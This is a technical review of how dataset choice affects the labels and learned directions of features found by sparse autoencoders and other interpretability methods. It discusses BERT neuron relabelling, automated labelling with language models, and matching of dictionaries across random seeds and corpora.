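# Dataset dependence of interpreted features in sparse coding and in other methods of representation analysis

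## What it means for a feature's interpretation to depend on the dataset

A neural network turns each input into a series of long lists of numbers on the way to its output. Interpretability researchers study those numbers to learn what the network represents. One common procedure is to find a pattern in the numbers, look at the inputs that bring it out most strongly, and describe what those inputs have in common, such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" or "sentences that open with a date". The procedure always runs on a particular collection of inputs, and a different collection can lead to a different description, or even to a different pattern. People nevertheless tend to read the description as a fact about the network alone.

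The problem matters for sparse coding, a family of methods that learns its patterns from data. Its usual modern form is the sparse autoencoder, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a standard tool. If a sparse autoencoder's results shift with the data, the shift could be a defect of the tool, something that happens to every method of this general type, or a fact about how the network works.

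### Activations, directions and labels

A network consists of layers, each of which takes in numbers from the layer before and passes numbers on. An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer produces for one input. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a layer produces one vector for each token. A neuron is a single coordinate of the vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, so each activation there is a point in 512-dimensional space.

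A direction is a vector in that same space. To find out how far an activation *x* extends along a direction *v*, one multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

$$s = v \cdot x = v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \dots + v_dx_d$$

This dot product is the activation's score on *v*. The simplest direction is a single neuron. In that case *v* has a 1 in the neuron's position and zeros elsewhere, so the score is the neuron's value.

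Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that directions can be meaningful because networks mostly do linear arithmetic, which makes it easy for the next layer to pick up a property stored along a direction in one step. They call such a property a feature, although they consider three definitions of the word without firmly committing to any. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure in activation space that predicts when a concept is present and also has a causal effect on what the network does with it.

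To find out what a direction responds to, researchers usually run every input in a dataset through the network, sort the inputs by score and select the highest-scoring ones, often ten or twenty. A person or, more recently, another language model reads these top-activating examples and writes a label describing what they share. The label addresses only half of the stricter definition, because it describes when the score is high but not what the network does as a result. It can also only reflect patterns that appear in the dataset.

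### Why researchers turned to sparse coding

Neurons are the obvious candidates for labelling, and some have a clear meaning, but many do not. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

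One explanation is that the network stores more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. They trained toy networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

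Rarity matters because overlapping features interfere only when they occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest possible case. Take two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and store them in a single number by subtracting the second from the first. A value of 1 means that the first is present, and −1 means that the second is. The only confusion comes when both are present, because they cancel to 0 and look like nothing. If each feature occurs independently with probability *p*, the share of a feature's variance that this readout recovers is

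$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At *p* = 0.01 that is about 0.99, and at *p* = 0.5 it is zero. The network and the readout are the same in both cases. So anyone who says a network's features are readable is assuming something about which inputs it will receive.

A neuron can be polysemantic even without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along two neurons, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, although the features still don't overlap and no information is lost. With or without superposition, the meaningful directions, if any exist, need not line up with the neurons, so researchers need a way to search for them.

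Sparse coding is such a search. It tries to write each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, called the dictionary. If the columns of a matrix *D* are the dictionary's vectors, and *z* is the list of coefficients that says how much of each vector to use, the aim is *x* ≈ *Dz* with nearly all of the entries in *z* equal to zero. For *N* activations, a standard version of the problem is to choose *D* and the coefficients so as to minimise

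$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\lVert x_n - Dz_n\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z_n\rVert_1\right)$$

while holding each column of *D* at length one. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients. The number λ sets the exchange rate between them. Counting the nonzero coefficients would be a more direct penalty, but, as Barez and colleagues explain, the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which leaves gradient-based training with nothing to follow.

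The idea is older than its use on artificial networks. Barez and colleagues trace it to neuroscientists who broke natural images down into sparse components and found that the components resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. In the classical methods a fresh optimisation finds the coefficients for each data point, which is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the dictionary and also learns to compute the coefficients in a single pass. Its two halves are an encoder and a decoder:

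$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder thus takes a dot product between the activation and each row of its weight matrix, adds an offset, and keeps only the positive results. The decoder multiplies each surviving coefficient by a column of its own matrix and adds everything up. Those columns are the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise

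$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\,\lVert w_i\rVert_2\right]$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the decoder column for coefficient *i*. Multiplying by the column's length closes a loophole: without it, training could shrink every coefficient and stretch every column, lowering the penalty while the reconstruction stayed the same. Several newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the largest few coefficients, but they still learn by reconstructing a body of activations.

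Many papers call the entries of such a dictionary features. Shi and colleagues prefer "latents" because, they say, the method has yet to show whether an entry matches one of the network's own features. Each latent has two vectors, a decoder column and an encoder row. The decoder column is what people normally mean by the latent's direction, and the encoder row determines when the latent is active, meaning that its coefficient is above zero. Researchers label a latent the same way they label a neuron, by reading the inputs on which its coefficient is highest.

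Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE over the classical algorithms because it could handle the billions of data points they thought necessary, and because they worried that a slower, more sophisticated algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot use. They learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents from their 512 neurons. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

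About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest of those dictionaries were "dead", meaning that they were not active anywhere in a sample of ten million tokens. Even this basic property depends on the sample, so a latent for something extremely rare could work correctly and still count as dead.

### Where the data come in

Between the making of a network and the testing of a label, there are four points at which somebody chooses a dataset.

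The pretraining data are the data on which the network learned. For the small model of Bricken and colleagues, these were 100 billion tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text. The dictionary-training data are the inputs whose activations are used to learn the dictionary. In the same study, they supplied 8 billion activations. The SAE's loss function includes an average over these activations, written as 𝔼. Barez and colleagues write that the average is over "a large corpus", which doesn't specify the corpus. The labelling data, often called the probe dataset, are the inputs that someone examines to write a label. The evaluation data are the inputs on which someone tests whether the label or the direction is valid.

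In practice, the data used to train a dictionary is often also used to evaluate the labels of its latents. Templeton and colleagues illustrated their labels with examples from the top 20 inputs in their SAE's training data. They then had a second language model judge how well the labels fitted on roughly 1,000 inputs per latent from the same data. The strongest activations matched the labels well, but a test of this design can't reveal what a latent does on kinds of input that the dictionary-training data lack. That requires different evaluation data. In a small example from the same paper, some latents learned from text alone were also active on images of the things in their labels. Bricken and colleagues had already written in 2023 that a description of when a latent is active should make sense on "a diverse dataset", possibly including artificial examples built to break it.

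Changing the pretraining data, unlike changing the other three, produces a different network with its own activation space. Any difference in what researchers then find may simply reflect what the two networks learned. The effect of the dataset is easier to isolate when researchers keep the network fixed and change only the data they use to study it.

### Three kinds of dependence

In the first kind, the label changes while the direction stays fixed. For example, two people describe the same neuron or latent in the same network differently because one examined it with a corpus of questions and the other with a corpus of encyclopedia articles. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported this for single neurons of a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*.

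In the second kind, the learned direction itself changes. When researchers train one dictionary on web text and another on medical notes, using the same layer of the same network, some vectors in the first have no counterpart in the second. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so a value of 1 means the same direction. The matched fraction is the share of one dictionary's latents that have a counterpart in the other above a stated similarity. It can fall below 100 per cent even when the data are identical, because SAEs start from random weights and can end up with different latents. The comparison therefore needs a seed baseline, which is the matched fraction between two dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point. Researchers can attribute a difference to the data only if the matched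 fraction falls below this baseline.

The third kind is a failure of transfer, where a label or direction that works on one dataset fails on another. Only the evaluation data change. A label fails on specificity when the latent is active on inputs unrelated to the label, and on sensitivity when the latent stays inactive on inputs that fit the label. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity but found sensitivity much harder to measure at scale, so a high score for a label often reflects only specificity. A direction can fail even when no label is involved. For example, a classifier built on it may sort news articles correctly but sort chat messages no better than chance.

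The first and third kinds overlap. If two readers give a direction incompatible labels, each label will probably do badly on the other reader's corpus. But a label can also fail on a second corpus where nobody would have found any pattern to describe, so its failure does not imply that the second corpus would produce an incompatible label.

An invented example shows how the first kind can arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, where the first coordinate measures how strongly a sentence involves a song title and the second does the same for dates. Someone studies the unit direction (0.8, 0.6), which mixes the two. Corpus A consists of questions about music, and its strongest sentences score 5 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second. Corpus B consists of historical articles, and its strongest sentences score 0 and 6.

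| Strongest sentences | Song titles | Dates | Score on (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 5 | 0 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.0 |
| Corpus B | 0 | 6 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 |

The reader of corpus A sees a list of song titles and labels the direction "song titles", while the reader of corpus B sees a list of dates and labels it "dates". Both have described their lists correctly, and the scores are close enough that neither would suspect a weak signal. Merging the corpora may not help either. If corpus A has ten sentences that score above 3.6, the top ten of the merged list will contain only song titles. Neither corpus has the inputs that fit the direction best. A sentence at (4, 3), with both a song title and a date, would score 5.0 even though it is weaker on each axis than the best sentences in the table.

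Sparse coding should help in this example. Any two directions at right angles can rebuild these sentences exactly, so the reconstruction error is the same for every such pair, but the sparsity penalty differs. With the two axes as the dictionary, the best sentence in corpus A needs one coefficient of size 5, for a penalty of 5. With (0.8, 0.6) and its perpendicular (0.6, −0.8), it needs two coefficients, of sizes 4 and 3, for a penalty of 7. For the best sentence in corpus B, the penalties are 6 with the axes and 8.4 with the other pair. A dictionary learned from both corpora therefore has a lower penalty if it uses the axes. A reader who then examined the song-title latent on corpus B would find it inactive and would have no reason to label it "dates".

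That result depends on the corpora, though. In a third corpus, where every song title came with its date and every sentence lay at (4, 3), the mixed direction would need a single coefficient of 5 and the two axes would need 4 and 3, so the penalty would favour the mixed direction. The step that removes the first kind of dependence can therefore introduce the second.

Researchers also interpret directions found by other methods. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property they have named in advance. A concept vector is a direction computed from examples with and without a concept, often as the difference between the two groups' average activations. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Which of the three kinds of dependence occur only with sparse coding?

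A neuron's direction is by definition a coordinate of the layer, so the choice of data for studying a finished network cannot change it, which rules out the second kind of dependence for neurons. The first and third kinds are still possible for neurons, so they are not unique to sparse coding. Probes, concept vectors and principal components all compute their directions from data, so they can show the second kind too. A probe or concept vector starts from a named property, which leaves less room for two readers to label it differently but does not guarantee that it will work on new inputs. Measurements are needed to determine how far each kind of direction moves when the data change, and whether the directions in a sparse dictionary move further than the rest.

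## Checking a label on a second dataset

The most direct test of whether a label depends on the data is to keep the direction fixed and label it again using different text. Neurons suit this test because their directions can't change with the dataset. Any change in the label must then come from the labelling data or the people who write the labels.

### The procedure

A researcher picks a direction in one layer of a trained network and makes a separate list of the top-activating examples from each of several corpora. Annotators label each list, and the researcher compares the labels.

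Annotators should work blind, because someone who knows that a list shows a neuron's top-activating examples will expect a pattern, and someone who knows that it comes from Wikipedia may expect dates and places. Some of the lists should be controls of random sentences from the same corpora, to help identify patterns that come from the corpus rather than the network. For example, ten random questions from a music forum will all have music in common.

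It would also help to run a control similar to the seed baseline for dictionaries, by drawing two separate samples from one corpus and labeling the same direction from each. If the labels still disagree, part of the disagreement between corpora must come from short lists or inconsistent annotators.

### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues followed most of this procedure in their 2021 study of BERT, a language model from 2018. They took the base version without any further training and looked at its final layer, which has 768 neurons. BERT places a special marker token in front of each sentence, and they used the marker's activation as a summary of the whole sentence. Their four corpora contained 624,712 sentences. Neuron 221 gave these results:

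| Corpus | Sentences | What the quoted top sentences for neuron 221 share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means and give its title |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They open with a date and report an event |
| Random sentences from Wikipedia | 203,736 | No examples published |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

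The Quora list alone would have suggested the label "song titles".

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team picked random neurons and random directions, which mix all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions. Two annotators read each list of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the list came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Lists of ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
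|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns in the top-activating lists were also stronger, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with about 5 in the random lists where annotators found a pattern. After the team merged annotations that meant the same thing, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

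The random directions are the most damaging part of the result, because annotators found patterns in their top sentences as often as they did for neurons. No training process chose these directions, and there is no particular reason to expect the network to use any one of them. A clear pattern in a top-ten list is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a direction. The study didn't use sparse coding, so its results also show that labels can change with the corpus without it. Whether a network with random weights would produce similar lists is a separate question.

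The average of 2.5 patterns is less reliable than the percentages. The study did not include the single-corpus control, so nobody knows how many patterns the annotators would have counted in four samples of Quora questions. Some of the 2.5 could come from short lists. The counts for the separate corpora add up to exactly 25, 33 and 29, which suggests that the percentages record each direction on one corpus only. The percentages measure how often a list looks meaningful, while the evidence that the meaning changes comes from the average and from individual cases such as neuron 221.

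### Why one direction gets several labels

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations, which can all be true. One is that the corpora occupy different regions of activation space. They trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's corpus from its activation, and it separated most of the corpora easily. The highest-scoring sentences from Quora and from the novels therefore lie in different regions, even when they score equally high along the same direction.

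They also compared the ranges of the top ten scores for every neuron and every pair of corpora. The ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, all ten sentences from one corpus scored higher than all ten from the other, so merging the corpora would have hidden the lower-scoring list, as in the earlier example with song titles and dates.

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, in the GPT-2 and Pythia models. They used 10,000 prompts from The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and argued that this diversity may protect their work from the BERT problem. Each of their 50 sets of top prompts drew on at least two of The Pile's component datasets, and most drew on four or more. But they concede that the problem could still occur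 if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in one kind of text, and they did not produce separate labels for each component dataset.

Their other argument is that a label like "promotes the word *go*" can't change with the labelling data, because finding such a neuron requires only the network's weights and no corpus. They chose neurons whose output weights closely match the vector for a particular word, so that a strong activation makes the model more likely to produce that word. The labels for the attention heads could change with the data, because GPT-4 wrote them after reading top prompts.

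Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns themselves to local clusters, since separate regions explain only why the patterns differ. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so if one sentence about census figures scores highly on some direction, its neighbours probably will too. An annotator then sees ten sentences about censuses, although the direction may be unrelated to censuses elsewhere in the space.

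They tested this by comparing two sets of dot products for each list: those between the top sentences and their ten nearest neighbours in the full space, and those among the top sentences themselves. If the list is just one neighbourhood, the two sets should look alike. With the sets as histograms *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, the locality score is

$$L(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\sum_i \min\big(h_1(i),\,h_2(i)\big)}{\sum_i \max\big(h_1(i),\,h_2(i)\big)}$$

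where *i* runs over the histogram's bars. For example, bars of heights 4, 5 and 1 compared with bars of heights 2, 5 and 3 give 8/12, or 0.67. Identical histograms give 1.

The average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one (*p* = 0.0004). The gap was clear within the Quora questions and the novels, but weaker in the two Wikipedia corpora, with *p*-values of 0.09 and 0.06. The team concluded that the patterns come mainly from local geometry. That seems too strong, since both averages are close to zero on a scale that runs to 1, but the difference suggests that neighbourhoods contribute.

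The effect does not seem to come entirely from a few odd sentences, because it persisted when the team removed the 1 per cent of sentences that lay furthest from the others, and again when they removed 10 per cent. In the Quora data, though, that 1 per cent took up 48 per cent of all places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons.

The remaining explanation is annotator error. The six annotators saw between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per list, so some labels probably reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

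### Concepts that hold in every corpus

These explanations led Bolukbasi and colleagues to distinguish three ways a network might represent a concept. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes more common. A dataset-level concept has such a direction, but only within the region that one dataset occupies. A global concept becomes more common along the same direction from any starting point. Someone who labels a direction and then uses it on new text assumes that the concept is global.

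To look for global concepts, the team used the frequency of individual tokens as a stand-in. They took 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into five equal groups by score and checked whether a token became steadily more common, or steadily less common, from the lowest group to the highest. Five different frequencies can come in 5! = 120 orders, and only two of those are steady, so chance alone would give

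$$\frac{2}{5!} = \frac{1}{60} \approx 1.7\%$$

in a single corpus. The actual rates were between 22.7 and 29.6 per cent, far above chance. The share of neuron–token pairs that were steady in all four corpora was 1.9 per cent. That looks close to 1.7 per cent, but the chance of a steady order in four independent corpora is (1/60)<sup>4</sup>, or about one in 13 million.

A stricter baseline than chance uses the observed rate of steady trends in each corpus and assumes that the corpora are independent. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.270 × 0.227 × 0.296 × 0.278 ≈ 0.5 per cent, so the observed 1.9 per cent is about four times as high. Most of the pairs with steady trends in all four corpora also move in the same direction in each, with about 0.8 per cent of all pairs rising in all four and 0.8 per cent falling in all four. If the directions were unrelated, only one in eight of the steady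 pairs would agree like this.

BERT has some global directions, but most trends in any one corpus are missing from at least one other. The tokens with the most cross-corpus trends were quotation marks and words such as "can", "is" and "are". An annotator who reads ten sentences about songs is unlikely to note that they contain the word "can". Even a direction that combines several global concepts can produce a confusing list, because the ten sentences may reflect different concepts and have nothing in common.

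The BERT study is limited to one model and a few dozen lists. It uses a single activation for each sentence, whereas researchers usually train SAEs on the activations of individual tokens. The team checked layers 2 and 7 only informally, although they believed the same thing happened there. The strongest objection is that the study relies on ten sentences from the very top of the range. Researchers have also relabelled image neurons with a second dataset.

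### Reading below the top

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, accept that the BERT result shows why it is important to choose the labelling data well or check labels on several datasets. But they think the result also arose because the annotators saw only highly activating inputs.

They describe the testing of a label as a comparison between two lists with one entry per input. One list records how active the neuron is, and the other records whether the label fits. Reading the top-activating examples measures specificity, as the share of active inputs that fit the label, but not sensitivity, the share of fitting inputs on which the neuron is active. (They call these quantities recall and precision, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

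Their example is a neuron that is active on pets. In a dataset of six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it is active on the dogs and the cat. The last column gives the intersection over union, which is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | Intersection over union |
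|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Specificity alone can't separate "pet" from "animal", and sensitivity alone can't separate "pet" from "dog".

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures that researchers use, or could use, to score labels. They started with the correct record of which inputs contain a concept and either deleted half of the positive entries or added false ones until the number of positive entries doubled. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. The specificity score never fell when they added false entries. Only five measures passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the F1 score and intersection over union. They consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient for a good measure.

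Even a good measure can fail if the sample is poor. Many studies save money by scoring a label on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, these include the SAE study by Bricken and colleagues. With 25 inputs of each kind, Pearson correlation detected the false entries for only 60 per cent of neurons, compared with 99.9 per cent under ordinary random sampling. A small random sample rarely includes an input that shows a label is too broad. Suppose that a latent is active on one input in 1,000 and that its label covers twice as many inputs as it should. The label then wrongly covers about one input in 1,000, so there is only a 2.5 per cent chance that 25 random inputs will include even one that exposes the mistake.

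Sampling only from the top of the range can also hide problems with specificity. In an invented example, a direction labeled "song titles" is active on 1,000 sentences of a corpus.

| Activation | Active sentences | With a song title | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Above 4, up to 8 | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| Above 0, up to 4 | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| All active sentences | 1,000 | 190 | 19% |

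A reader who checked only the top ten or twenty sentences would find no exceptions to the label, yet it is wrong for 81 per cent of the sentences on which the direction is active. Perhaps the direction responds to any name in quotation marks, and most strongly to song titles. If the corpus has 400 sentences with song titles, the direction is also inactive on 210 of them, which a list of active sentences would omit.

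Bricken and colleagues found a milder version of this in a real latent for Arabic script. They checked it over its whole range of activations, using a formula that estimates how likely a token is to be Arabic from its characters. Arabic made up 98 per cent of the tokens with an activation above 5, but only 25 per cent of those on which the latent was barely active. Over the whole range, the share was 81 per cent. The label is still good, because Arabic accounts for just 0.13 per cent of the training text and so is almost 200 times as common as usual even among the weakest activations. The latent also missed some Arabic, such as certain instances of the prefix that means "the", and another latent was active exactly there.

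They had reason to care most about the strongest activations because, in their one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation. A mistake about strong activations therefore matters more than a mistake about weak ones. They note that this argument is less certain for larger models. It also assumes that the goal is to explain the latent's effect on the output. Someone who uses the latent as a detector and counts every activation above zero as a detection would care about the weak activations too.

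Reading the full range would probably have raised doubts about neuron 221 sooner, but it can't replace a second corpus. The Quora dataset contains only questions. If none of them opens with a date and then reports an event, even reading the whole dataset won't show how the neuron responds to such sentences.

### Automated labels for latents

People can't read top-activating examples for millions of latents, so language models now write most of the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical system in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens of text through the network and its SAE. For each latent, they collect 40 excerpts of 32 tokens on which it is active, mark the active tokens, and have a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a label. A scoring model then uses the label to try to pick out the excerpts on which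 the latent is active from a mixture of active and inactive ones.

In the detection test, the scoring model judges whole excerpts. In the fuzzing test, it is given excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. Both tests usually use 100 active excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. A random label scores about 0.51 on either test. Labels for SAE latents scored significantly better than labels for neurons, so on a single corpus sparse coding seems to produce directions that are easier to describe.

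The score depends on which excerpts each model receives. When Paulo and colleagues wrote labels from top excerpts alone, the labels were narrower and did worse on weaker activations. One such label described a latent as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. A label written from the full range of excerpts added zones, cushions and words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. Sampling the full range improved scores on average, but it can obscure a pattern that is clear in the top excerpts. For another latent, the top excerpts led to a clear label about food and leftovers with a detection score of 0.89, while excerpts from the full range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

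The choice of inactive excerpts also affects the test. Most latents are active on less than 0.1 per cent of the text, so a random inactive excerpt rarely contains the word that activates a given latent. The test then can't show whether the latent responds to that word everywhere or only in a certain context, so a label that is too broad may score well.

The choice of corpus determines which latents can be labelled at all. Paulo and colleagues counted activations for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B model. On 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large public text collection, an average of 30 per cent of the latents in each layer were active no more than 200 times, and 15 per cent were never active. On a version of The Pile, which they considered closer to the data used to train the dictionary, those figures fell to 15 per cent and 1 per cent.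 In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, only around 10 per cent were active fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2. They suggest that the larger dictionary learned more latents specific to its dataset.

A latent with fewer than 200 activations has barely enough examples for the 40 excerpts in the labelling step and the 100 in the test. The counts above also depend on passage length. They come from passages of 256 tokens, and with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5 per cent of latents were never active. Whether a latent is ever active can therefore depend on how the text was prepared as much as on what it was about.

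Paulo and colleagues also came close to repeating the BERT test on latents. They labelled latents of the same Gemma SAE from RedPajama-v2 and from The Pile, got median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76, and concluded that the choice between the two corpora hardly matters. But they compared the labels' scores, not their wording. Two labels for the same latent can both score 0.75 and still describe different things, just as "song titles" and "dates" might both do well for neuron 221 on the corpora they came from. The comparison also gives no information about latents active in only one of the corpora.

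Labels based on what a latent does to the output may be less prone to this problem. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made the model produce words about reputation, although its activations on ordinary text had no simple description. Some latents with poor activation-based labels had a clear effect on the output. They cite earlier arguments that such causal evidence holds up better when the data change, but they did not test this on a second corpus.

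None of these studies relabels the same latents using a second corpus and compares the two sets of labels. This would require little beyond the existing system. Researchers could write one label per latent from each corpus and score every label on both. A label that scores 0.75 on its own corpus and 0.74 on the other describes something that holds in both, while one that drops to 0.55 has the same fault as "song titles". Labels from two samples of the same corpus would show how much of the drop to expect even without a change of corpus.

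## Comparing dictionaries learned from different data

Relabelling a latent on a second corpus leaves its direction unchanged. Researchers test whether the direction itself depends on the data by training a second dictionary on different data and counting how many latents from the first have a counterpart in the second.

### Matching two dictionaries

The two SAEs should be trained on the same layer of the same network and differ in only one factor, such as the corpus. If they also differ in size or length of training, any of these differences could cause a low matched fraction.

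The latents in an SAE have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling the rows of an SAE's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way gives an SAE with the same latents that computes the same function. Latent 500 in one dictionary therefore need not correspond to latent 500 in another. Researchers have to search for matching latents, usually by computing the cosine similarity between decoder columns.

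There are two common ways to search. Best match takes each latent in the first dictionary and picks the most similar latent in the second, even if other latents have already picked it. The Hungarian algorithm pairs off the latents one to one and finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. An invented example with two latents in each dictionary shows how the results can differ:

| Cosine similarity | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
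|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Latent A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Best match assigns both A1 and A2 to B1. The Hungarian algorithm instead chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90, so the algorithm chooses the first. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, the matched fraction is 100 per cent under best match and 50 per cent under the Hungarian algorithm.

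The choice between the Hungarian algorithm and best match seems to matter little for real dictionaries of equal size. Paulo and Belrose prefer the Hungarian algorithm but got essentially the same matched fraction with best match. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used best match because it requires much less computation, and found that the two methods matched almost the same sets of latents, with an intersection over union of 0.978.

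Most studies set the threshold at 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a match at this threshold is unlikely to occur by chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by rotating one of their dictionaries at random, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No pair reached 0.7 after the rotation.

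Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule that also compares encoders. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns, and count a latent as shared only if both runs match it to the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7. The fractions of latents matched under this rule are not directly comparable with fractions based on the decoder alone.

### The seed baseline

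Paulo and Belrose measured this baseline with two SAEs of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs trained on the first 8 billion tokens of The Pile in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Under the strict rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared only 30 per cent.

Many unmatched latents still look meaningful. One latent in the first Pythia SAE was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably not have found the citation latent, and might have attributed its absence to the corpus.

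The share of latents without a counterpart falls slowly as the number of SAEs grows. When Paulo and Belrose used nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the baseline for individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match:

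$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

They call a latent stable if this share is at least 95 per cent and unstable if it is at most 5 per cent. The share averaged about 75 per cent, so two of these SAEs should match on about three quarters of their latents. That is far above the 42 per cent for Pythia-160M, partly because the network and SAE are different and partly because the test uses only the decoder. A seed baseline from one study therefore can't be used to judge the corpora in another.

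The design of the SAE has a large effect too. Besides the original ReLU design, the team tested TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest coefficients for each token, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent and set any coefficient below it to zero. These are some of the results for GPT-2:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
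|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. The ReLU SAE in the table reconstructs the activations less well, but the JumpReLU SAE explains as much variance as the TopK SAE above it and has a third as many unstable latents, so greater consistency doesn't always come with worse reconstruction.

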